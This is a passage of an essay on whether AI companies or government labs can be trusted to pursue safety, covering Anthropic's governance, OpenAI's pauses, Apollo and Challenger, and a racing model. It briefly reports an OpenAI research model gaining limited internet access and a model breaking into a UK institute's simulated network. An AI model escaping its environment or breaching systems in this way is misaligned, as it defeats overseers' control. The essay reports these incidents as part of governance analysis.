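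Many critics accepted that the old policy was unworkable but objected to how Anthropic had used it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought Anthropic should never have published a promise it couldn't keep, and that it had gained a lot of goodwill from the promise. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to break the commitment in practice, but still considered it a broken promise. Ruben Bloom noticed a pattern in which employees reassured him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, then pointed to the scaling policy instead when it did.

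Williams and Freund were negative about Anthropic's new policy at first but became more favourable. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to one that the company would abandon under pressure. They also liked what replaced the old commitment. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some used only internally. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that competitors are just as dangerous, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. But the company sets the goals and assesses its own progress, and it has promised an outside review only under narrow conditions.

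The honesty is an improvement, though it leaves outsiders with less to check. Under the old policy, they could at least ask whether Anthropic had crossed a stated line and stopped. Now they have to judge whether its leaders weighed the risks sensibly, based on reports those leaders approve. Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026).

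### Who controls Anthropic

If promises about future behaviour are unreliable, a company might instead give power to people who don't profit from breaking them, as Anthropic has tried to do. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that the law requires to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors must also consider the people the company's conduct materially affects.

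This protects directors who choose safety over profit, but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over whether directors balanced the two properly, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone who lost their home in a disaster caused by an AI model could sue over the damage, but couldn't challenge how the directors had weighed safety against profit.

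How votes are allocated matters more. Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
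| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, chosen for their knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its Class T stock generally lets it appoint and dismiss most of the directors. The founders' single Class F share gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. An investor who bought every Class A share on the market still could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

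Investors therefore can't order Anthropic to put profit first, but they can sell their shares. The share price matters to the founders and employees, who also own stock. It also affects how cheaply the company can raise more money, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need even more computing than it has ordered. He also pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. They may have a very large financial stake, while the trustees have none. Habryka wrote that the senior employees he had argued with about the scaling policy were by then worth at least tens of millions of dollars.

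OpenAI, for example, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he returned within five days. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26 per cent and the power to appoint the corporation's directors.

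Because of that stake, the Foundation has more to give away when OpenAI's shares rise, which is an important difference from Anthropic's Trust. In 2023, OpenAI's board had full control on paper but still lost to employees who owned shares and had somewhere else to go. The same could happen at either company. Anthropic's trustees have not yet faced a public fight of that kind, so nobody knows how they would do. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

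### What the companies have given up

Despite these pressures, both companies have held back models or stopped work. A company that cared only about profit would sometimes do the same, so whether each case is evidence of other motives depends on what it cost the company and whether the company stood to make or save money by it.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was so good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, although the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards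 that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The restriction cost Anthropic about two months of general sales of its best model, a real sacrifice, though its revenue still rose about fourteenfold that half-year. Waiting also made business sense. If a customer had used the model to break into a bank, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and a hostile Congress. The restriction also showed every large company that Anthropic had something its competitors did not, and because Anthropic was ahead, customers had few better alternatives in the meantime. A purely commercial firm with cautious lawyers might well have made the same decision.

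OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the following months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules…* From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

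OpenAI has not said what either pause cost. The September pause lasted eleven days, a little over a fifth of the 49-day median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases this year, so it may have delayed the next model slightly. The new restrictions could be a greater burden in the long run because they affect every training run. But OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop. A model that gets out of its test environment could expose the company's secrets or attack someone who then sues, and most manufacturers would halt a production line after an accident like that. The pauses also came in a quarter when, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI, so pausing was less risky for OpenAI.

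OpenAI's pauses count against the claim that a frontier company can never stop on its own. Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a safety policy. The pauses were probably too short to prove him wrong, and the September shutdown of OpenAI's top models seems to have been caused by a specific accident rather than a general judgement that the technology was becoming too dangerous.

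In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said the whole industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Mowshowitz had understood from the prospectus that the company would not do most of this alone. But on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

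The release pause is better evidence than the Mythos restriction because it covers new advanced models in general and began just after the company took on public shareholders, though it is only days old. Anthropic can keep earning from the models it already sells, so the cost will depend on how long the pause lasts and what competitors release in the meantime. The pause may not cover training, in which case Anthropic could keep building stronger models and using them for its own research. That would keep it at the frontier while giving its safeguards time to improve.

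Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also proposed principles for AI legislation. Laws that slowed every developer would spare Anthropic the disadvantage of slowing down alone, so the essay served its commercial interests as well as its stated mission. The proposal could still be sincere, because a company that believed it couldn't stop alone would ask for such laws.

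### Where profit favours safety

The commercial reasons for these decisions show that the safe choice is often also the profitable one. Businesses that let an AI model handle their code or accounts don't want it to deceive them, and most of Anthropic's customers can leave quickly if its model does. Anthropic's reputation for being careful is also part of what it sells. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company listed Amodei's personal reputation among the risks to its business.

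A company can also lose customers by taking a stand. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, it had to warn investors that the dispute might cause "significant reputational harm" and lead some customers to delay or avoid buying its products.

Liability gives a company another reason to be careful, but only up to a point. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover the worst accidents. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Damage beyond that is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision, so the company has little financial reason to consider it.

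Suppose, as a rough example, that a safety measure costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of a $15 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The measure is worth $15 billion to the world as a whole (0.001 × $15 trillion), so the company should adopt it. But if the company is worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders can't lose more than that, so the measure is worth at most $1.5 billion to them and they would do better to risk the disaster. In general, if a measure lowers the probability of a disaster by d, shareholders have reason to spend up to d × V on it, where V is the company's value, while society has reason to spend up to d × H, where H is the larger harm the disaster would cause.

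Profit is therefore a fairly good motive for preventing failures that customers notice, such as leaked data or unreliable answers, but a much weaker one for guarding against the rare, enormous disasters that Anthropic says it exists to prevent. For those disasters, the incentive premise depends on the founders, employees and trustees caring about something other than the company's value.

### When the government owns shares

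A government has to deal with the damage from a disaster whoever caused it, so it has more reason than a shareholder to consider the full harm. In June 2026, President Trump said that the American government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Days earlier, Bernie Sanders had made a similar case for his proposed 50 per cent public stake and wealth fund.

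A state that owned shares would take on some of an investor's motives. If it owned half of Anthropic, its stake would be worth about $750 billion at the offering price. If a long pause reduced the share price by 10 per cent, the public would lose $75 billion on paper, and the official who ordered the pause would have to defend that loss. If the fund paid out money to citizens, many voters would notice the loss. The government already has a similar interest because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, but few people follow a company's tax bill as closely as they would follow a payment to themselves.

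The strength of the motive would depend on who managed the shares. Managers whose job was to maximise the fund's returns would have the same reasons as any other investor to oppose a pause. Parliament or Congress could tell them to put safety first, but would then have to accept lower returns, and the plan is popular because it promises returns.

Owning shares would not necessarily give the government control. If it bought ordinary Class A stock in Anthropic, the founders would still outvote it on general matters and the Trust would still choose most of the board. The government would gain a financial reason to want rapid growth but no new power to insist on safety. To get that power, it could demand special voting rights, or buy the whole company, as Schneier and his co-author propose.

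The government could still regulate the companies by law, but it would have a conflict of interest. Under a law like the draft SAFE AI Act, a Commerce Secretary who blocked a dangerous model could cut billions of dollars from the value of the public's investment. A government safety lab with no product and no shares would avoid that conflict, which is one of the main attractions of the state version of the frontier argument.

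## What does national prestige do to a government lab?

A government safety lab has no customers, but it still has to persuade politicians to fund it. One thing politicians want from an expensive lab is prestige, the admiration of voters and foreign governments. The easiest way to earn it is to be visibly first at something. Anyone can understand that a country has put the first person into orbit or trained the world's best AI model, and the leader who funded the work can announce it on television.

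Most of what a safety lab ought to produce is harder to show off than a new model. A finding that some training method stops working on larger models interests few people outside the field. If the lab decides a model is too dangerous to train, it has nothing to show, and many voters will think the country has fallen behind. A lab that depends on leaders who want prestige will therefore be tempted to train the next model even when safety research doesn't require it.

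Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon in 1969, is a good test of whether this happens. A civilian agency ran it with public money, and President Kennedy, who set the goal, taped some of his conversations about his reasons.

### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

On 12 April 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later, Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space or a trip around the Moon. Kennedy had not yet chosen a destination, but he wanted a programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, replied within eight days that the goal should be "leadership", and that a Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 was the first dramatic project the United States could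 win.

In November 1962, Kennedy met James Webb, the head of NASA, to discuss whether Apollo needed about $400 million more that year to avoid delays. Dwayne Day prepared the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* from Kennedy's recording. Kennedy asked whether the Moon landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said it was only one of them. Webb wanted the country to be pre-eminent in space generally, which included a lot of science. Kennedy told him that Apollo was "in a sense a race" and that the other programmes could wait six or nine months. He said the government shouldn't otherwise be spending so much "because I'm not that interested in space".

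Kennedy believed that the United States was already ahead scientifically and had launched two or three times as many satellites as the Soviet Union. He complained that nobody believed it because the Soviets had the more impressive rocket. He compared this to a machine at Stanford that was costing $125 million and was supposedly the best in the world, though someone had to remind him that it was a particle accelerator. "I'm sorry, that's wonderful, but nobody knows anything about it!" he said. A government safety lab could easily do excellent work and get just as little recognition.

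Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned that nobody knew what the Moon's surface was like and that a wrong guess could end in disaster. Kennedy agreed that anything essential to the landing was justified but called the rest secondary. A president focused on prestige might likewise pay for safety research that helps a lab train its next model, but not for research into whether the lab should train that model.

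NASA's managers also resisted going faster. Webb doubted that the extra money would bring the landing forward much, and Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official, said that a crash programme could take longer if it ran into trouble. Kennedy badly wanted to win, but he listened to them and left the question of the extra money open.

The race was partly imaginary at that point. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, the Soviets had not yet committed to landing on the Moon and did not think the Americans were serious about it. Kennedy's enthusiasm did not last. In a September 1963 recording released by the JFK Library (2011), he worried that without a military use the programme "does look like a stunt". A safety lab that had justified itself by prestige might face the same pressure to find a military purpose.

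### The deadline and the fire

Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s. In 1963, George Mueller, NASA's new head of human spaceflight, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. He cut the planned uncrewed flights of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, from six to three, and NASA eventually flew only two before putting people on board. Each flight tested all of the rocket's parts at once instead of adding them one at a time. The deadline led NASA to do fewer tests, but the rocket was not necessarily less safe, because a full test can reveal problems that partial ones miss, and the approach worked.

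On 27 January 1967, a fire in an Apollo capsule killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a ground test. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, even though it had commissioned research on oxygen fires. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blamed overconfidence and complacency after years of successful flights with pure oxygen, rather than haste.

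However, the committee also printed testimony from Webb, who ran NASA, that suggests haste played a part. He said that some of the changes NASA made after the fire, such as removing flammable material from the capsule, drew on knowledge it had beforehand, "which we could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". This is probably the best evidence from Apollo that the deadline made the programme more dangerous.

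After the fire, NASA strictly limited flammable material, developed a quick-opening hatch, and set up a flight safety office independent of the people running the flights. The first crewed flight slipped by 17 or 18 months. The committee found no fault with the delay and wrote that safety had to come first even if NASA missed its target dates. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that postponing the landing into the 1970s for safety's sake "would in no way be a political or technical disaster".

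NASA never gave up the deadline, even after the fire. According to its official history, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, critics asked whether there was really a space race to justify the hurry, and Webb and Mueller successfully defended the schedule. In 1968, with the landing craft running late, NASA manager George Low argued for sending Apollo 8 around the Moon without it. He wanted to keep up momentum and pre-empt the Soviets (Smithsonian Magazine, 2018), but the plan depended on Apollo 7 first proving that the redesigned spacecraft was safe.

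Prestige probably helped safety as well as harming it. More dead astronauts would have humiliated the country, so leaders who wanted admiration had a strong reason to prevent public accidents. They had less reason to worry about problems that nobody outside the programme knew about. In late 1965, a NASA task force found serious failings at the company building the Apollo capsule, but NASA didn't tell the Senate committee. NASA officials testified that these failings had nothing to do with the fire. Brooke and Percy still feared that, without the deaths, important shortcomings might never have come to light.

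The main difficulty in using Apollo to reassure anyone about a government AI lab is that Apollo shows a government racing for prestige can respond to a disaster, but not that it can stop in time to avoid one. NASA slowed down after three people had died in an accident that engineers could investigate and largely explain. A safety lab might have to slow down before anything had visibly gone wrong, on evidence as unclear as the "grey zone" that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

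### Challenger and the loss of Apollo's safety habits

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its booster rockets had failed to contain the burning fuel. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* that NASA had been aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained it. Crews were getting less time to train. Spare parts were so scarce that 45 of the roughly 300 parts Challenger needed came from other shuttles. NASA held a major safety review for Challenger's last flight while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so the reviewers could not consider the damage that inspectors later found in that shuttle's booster seals.

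The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". It accepted that Congress and the administration had helped to create this pressure. Engineers had recognised the problem with the joints early enough to redesign them, but NASA and its contractor put schedules and cost ahead of safety.

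NASA was under pressure partly because it wanted to impress people. It added a senator to one crew and a congressman to another late in planning, and it organized a spectacular rescue of two stranded satellites in ten months. Such missions took staff away from routine work. One manager told the Rogers Commission that planners' objections to late changes carried little weight because "the political aspects of the decision are so overwhelming."

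Most of the pressure on NASA resembled commercial pressure. NASA had promised customers that the shuttle would carry their satellites on time, and it wanted to show that flying was cheap and routine. The House committee thought that trying to become "a quasicompetitive business operation" had shifted NASA's priorities from safety to productivity. Challenger is therefore also a warning about publicly owned labs that try to support themselves with commercial revenue. The presidential inquiry found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch that day. Politicians had influenced the decision indirectly, through expectations they had set years earlier.

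The Rogers Commission also found that NASA's safety procedures had been at their best during Apollo. It called exacting thoroughness the "hallmark" of that programme and thought such thoroughness might have let NASA cope with the shuttle's schedule. By 1986, the chief engineer's office at headquarters had 20 people. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's maintainability, reliability and quality assurance, and another spent a tenth. Nobody invited a safety representative to the conference call about Challenger the night before its launch.

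Prestige had mixed effects on safety during the Moon race, which put astronauts under a tight deadline but also funded a large and demanding safety programme. A government AI lab might be safest while the country is proud of it and money is plentiful, and at greater risk when it has to justify a smaller budget with frequent results. That shift could also be hard to reverse. After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that decisions by politicians and NASA had combined to cause disaster for a second time. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she warned that the same pressures remained.

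### Why careful teams cut corners

The leaders of a government AI lab would not want a catastrophe, just as Apollo's managers did not want anyone to die. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why teams that fear a disaster might risk one anyway.

In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

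A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is its hostility towards that team ("enmity" in the paper). A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader takes precautions s, the rival can overtake it only by reducing its own precautions to slightly below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to the rival. If the rival lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the rival values that success at 1 − e. Staying behind is therefore worth s(1 − e). The rival gains by cutting corners if

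s − D > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore keep precautions of at most D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. If it tries to be more careful than that, the rival will cut corners to overtake it.

With a lead of 0.2 and a rival whose hostility is 0.4, the leader can keep precautions of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. The rival then gets 0.3 whether it overtakes (0.5 − 0.2) or stays behind (0.5 × 0.6), so it has no reason to reduce its own precautions. If the rival's hostility doubles to 0.8, the leader's precautions fall to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to three in four. The leader would need to double its lead to get back to 0.5.

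This is a problem for the incentive premise because the limit depends on the rival's hostility, even if everyone at the leading lab still cares about safety. A lab full of conscientious researchers would still have to cut its precautions if its government insisted on staying first. In the rough condition for training, p × G > A, the probability p that the lab stays faithful to its purpose could fall without any of its staff changing their minds.

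The real world is safer than the model in some ways, since some safety work also makes AI systems more useful and so doesn't slow a team down. It could also be worse, because politicians who doubted that AI was dangerous would take more risks than the model implies. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, since a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to hurry. But their model assumes that the rival is racing. In 1962, Kennedy didn't know what the Soviets were doing, so he raced them to the Moon before they had decided to go.

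### Are states worse rivals than companies?

There are reasons to expect states to be more hostile than companies, though no one can measure the hostility of either on this scale. When a company loses a race, its investors may lose a fortune, but its staff can find other jobs and still live under the same laws. A government that loses to a military rival may fear for the country's independence. Prestige adds to the hostility. A Soviet Moon landing would have taught the world much the same things as an American one, but Kennedy mainly wanted to beat the Soviets, so his hostility in the model's sense was probably close to 1.

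The effect of prestige depends a lot on which states are racing. The French government might be annoyed if a British lab built the first safe superhuman AI, but it would hardly consider this as bad as a catastrophe. Companies can also distrust each other, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic distrusted Google and Meta, though much of that distrust was fear that the rival would be careless. In the model, such fear is about the rival's precautions, so it would disappear if the rival proved that its AI was safe, while a desire to be first for its own sake would remain.

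States may have longer leads, however. A leading American company's closest competitor is often another American company, so the country can be further ahead of its nearest foreign rival than any one company is ahead of its closest competitor. Suppose a company leads by 0.05 and its competitor's hostility is 0.2, while its country leads by 0.2 and the foreign rival's hostility is 0.8. Both leaders can keep precautions of 0.25, because the country's lead and the hostility it faces are both four times as large as the company's. States would race more safely than companies only if their leads grew by a larger factor than the hostility they faced, which seems doubtful for the United States and China.

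### Merging the Western projects

A government could try to lengthen its lead by combining companies into one national project. The research group Forethought examined this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it described as a rough research note. A single project would reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain them and teams inside one project could still compete. The merger would also remove some useful competition, because rival companies have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible.

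Forethought could not tell whether merging Western projects would make the race with China better or worse. Pooling the West's computers might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or even by trying to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large American bureaucracy might also innovate less.

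If the government had justified the project by promising to beat China, its leaders would also find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead. In the model, a longer lead allows more precautions, but someone still has to choose to take them. Kennedy's successors had a similar problem with Apollo, since a president who had told voters that the country must win would have struggled to tell them it was far enough ahead to slow down.

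Forethought was very uncertain but thought merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. The only claim it made confidently was that nobody should be very sure merging would help.

Hammond's government project would have worked alongside the companies rather than replacing them. Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. A lab that kept its models on sealed computers and published no record-setting capability results might not count as another team. But a lab under pressure to earn prestige would probably want to announce such results, and other developers would then try to beat them.

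### The language of current proposals

In the United States, much of the language is about winning. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons noted in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that a commission advising Congress on China called in 2024 for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Hammond had used the same comparison for his safety project, which could end up sharing a name, buildings and quite possibly a budget with the program the commission proposed.

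Gibbons argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepted that they highlight the danger of letting one person make enormous decisions, since an American president can order a nuclear strike alone and a company's chief executive can decide to release a powerful model. But much of the harm from a released model would come later, when other people misused it, while a nuclear weapon kills people directly. She thought the government needed time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a race reduces that time.

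The analogy also fits a safety lab poorly because the lab's discoveries could be worth sharing with rivals. If an American lab found a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, Americans would be safer if Chinese developers used it too, whereas a country gains little from a bomb if its enemy also gets one. A government that saw the lab as a weapons project might keep such a discovery secret.

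European proposals are more about catching up. The headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) is the view of an EU envoy. A few days later, Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reported that European countries had agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab, a joint venture with private companies that is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027. The lab is reportedly meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. It may also do safety research, but it is not a government safety lab in the frontier argument's sense.

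The lab will start with a little over €1 billion. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, had earlier proposed a public-private "CERN for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory. CFG's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* estimated that a world-class AI developer would cost €30–35 billion over three years, about a third of the EU's seven-year research programme. CFG wanted Europe to specialise in trustworthy models, but also wrote about catching up and becoming a global leader.

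The new lab's initial funding is about a thirtieth of that estimate. It would pay for roughly three weeks of Anthropic's research computing at the rate of early 2026. More money may follow, but politicians can get some of the prestige of a frontier lab by announcing one, long before they pay for it. The result could be a lab that discusses frontier AI but can't study it, when the same money could have paid for a lot of safety testing.

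### Can a country be proud of safety?

Supporters of a government safety lab can reply that a lab can earn prestige in ways other than winning a race. CERN is famous for open scientific collaboration and belongs to no single nation. Hoos and Irgens, who help lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, argued that the European Commission had borrowed CERN's name for its AI plans without copying what made CERN work. Twelve countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954. It has stable, decades-long public funding, independence from industry and from any one government, and a governing body on which each member has a scientific and a political delegate.

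Under those arrangements, an AI lab with long-term funding would have less need for a triumph before the next budget. Sharing a lab would also reduce hostility between its members, since all of them could take credit for its success. Armstrong and his co-authors recommended joint projects for much the same reason. Kennedy proposed a joint Moon mission to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in June 1961, ten days after announcing the American one, and tried again in 1963. Khrushchev wasn't interested, but Kennedy evidently thought that cooperation could serve the country as well as competition.

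CERN would be harder to copy in AI than its admirers suggest. Physicists there can publish almost everything they discover because their findings have little use as weapons. An AI lab could publish its safety methods, but it would have to keep the weights of its most dangerous models secret. CERN is also admired partly for being first to make discoveries such as the Higgs boson. Even Hoos and Irgens argued for their version mainly as a way to strengthen Europe's economy and technological sovereignty. Members of a European lab might cooperate with each other and still race against the United States and China.

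A country might win admiration more easily by testing models than by training them. The UK AI Security Institute made news when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its simulated company network, and Britain got credit for testing a model it had not built. A test in which the model behaved well would have attracted less attention, so even a testing institute has some reason to prefer alarming results. But an institute that looks too hard for danger does much less harm than a lab that trains a dangerous model in order to be first.

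## How do security agencies influence a government lab, and can a company resist them better?

Hammond wanted the Department of Energy or another civilian agency to run his government project. But military and intelligence agencies would take an interest in any lab that held one of the country's most capable AI models. They might run the lab themselves or influence it while a civilian agency stayed formally in charge.

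### Who would run a government project?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the results of a forecasting workshop that tried to quantify this. The eleven participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and two AI companies.

The organisers asked participants to imagine that someone in the United States builds, by the end of 2035, an AI system that makes research on better algorithms ten times faster. They then asked how likely it was that the first such system would come from a project led by the American government. To count as leading the project, the government had to decide when development started and stopped, and end up with a copy of the model that it could use as it liked. The average answer was 34 per cent.

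The participants gave only 4 percentage points of this to a government lab doing the whole job itself. They thought a government-led consortium of several labs (14 per cent) or a single private contractor (9 per cent) was more likely. They gave another 4 per cent to the government nationalising a company partway through, and 3 per cent to the government legally compelling a company to do the work. Four participants thought government labs were too far behind in computing power, and especially in skilled people, to get there first.

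The 4 per cent is not the chance that the government will set up a safety lab or that such a lab will train a frontier model. A lab that reached the threshold six months after OpenAI would count as a failure under the question, even though it could still do useful safety research. The low figure is a bigger problem for Hammond, who wanted the state to get ahead of the market.

The participants also gave a 46 per cent chance that, if a government-led project succeeded, the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would make most of the main decisions. This estimate covers all five kinds of project, so the figure for a government lab alone could be different. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 16 per cent chance (0.34 × 0.46) that the first such system comes from a project under military or intelligence control, assuming that someone in the United States builds one by 2035.

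The participants were very unsure, and their 90 per cent intervals for the main question ran, on average, from 11 to 61 per cent. The policy experts gave higher estimates than the forecasters, both for a government-led project (40 per cent against 28) and for military or intelligence control of it (53 per cent against 40). The organisers later checked who had controlled past government-led technology projects, and a simple average suggested a 77 per cent chance of military or intelligence control. Eleven people are a very small sample, and three hours of discussion barely changed their minds. Still, people who knew these agencies well thought the agencies were about as likely as not to end up in charge of a government-led project, so anyone proposing a civilian lab needs to explain what would prevent that.

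### How agencies could influence a civilian lab

Security agencies can probably influence a government lab most easily through funding. Three workshop participants pointed out that the Pentagon has a large budget and that its spending has more bipartisan support. A safety lab short of money could take Pentagon contracts and would then do more of the work the Pentagon wanted. It might study whether models can attack computer networks and neglect whether they manipulate ordinary users. The Pentagon wouldn't have to suppress anything, because the lab would never start projects nobody was funding. Agencies can also set priorities by defining the danger, as the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) already does with the hacking standard for covered models.

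Security officials would also affect whom the lab could hire, because anyone who handles classified material needs a clearance. One participant thought that military involvement might shut out foreign nationals, which could be a substantial loss given how many of them work at the leading AI companies. Clearances can also discourage dissent. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, lost his clearance in 1954 after a hearing at which officials questioned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A safety researcher whose clearance was revoked would no longer have access to the evidence behind their warnings.

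Classification would limit what the lab could publish. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without having exchanged a key in advance. GCHQ kept the discovery secret until 1997, but American academics made it independently and published it in 1976, and it now protects online payments. If a government lab classified a safety method, AI companies might have to wait years for someone else to discover it.

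A government lab has good reasons to classify some safety research, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would also help attackers. The lab could still warn the public in general terms. But outside researchers couldn't check the warning, and voters would find it hard to judge whether the lab was doing its job.

Hammond's plan also depended on secure government sites. An agency controlling a site could decide who came in, including the academics Hammond wanted to study the models. It might also decide whose work ran first on the computers. If a safety experiment needed the whole data centre for a month, the agency could easily postpone it during a military crisis, and the lab might have to judge a new model without the results.

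The most serious conflict may be over who gets to use the lab's discoveries first. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft. The agency warned the company only after learning that someone might have stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Attackers soon used the tool in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. A safety lab that had to offer its findings to such an agency first might have to keep quiet about a dangerous weakness in commercial AI models because the agency was exploiting it.

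### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

A government project can also outlive the reason its staff joined. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission examined captured papers in Strasbourg and found that the German programme was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued at full speed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

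Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Rotblat had thought he was working to deter Hitler, but in 1985 he recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

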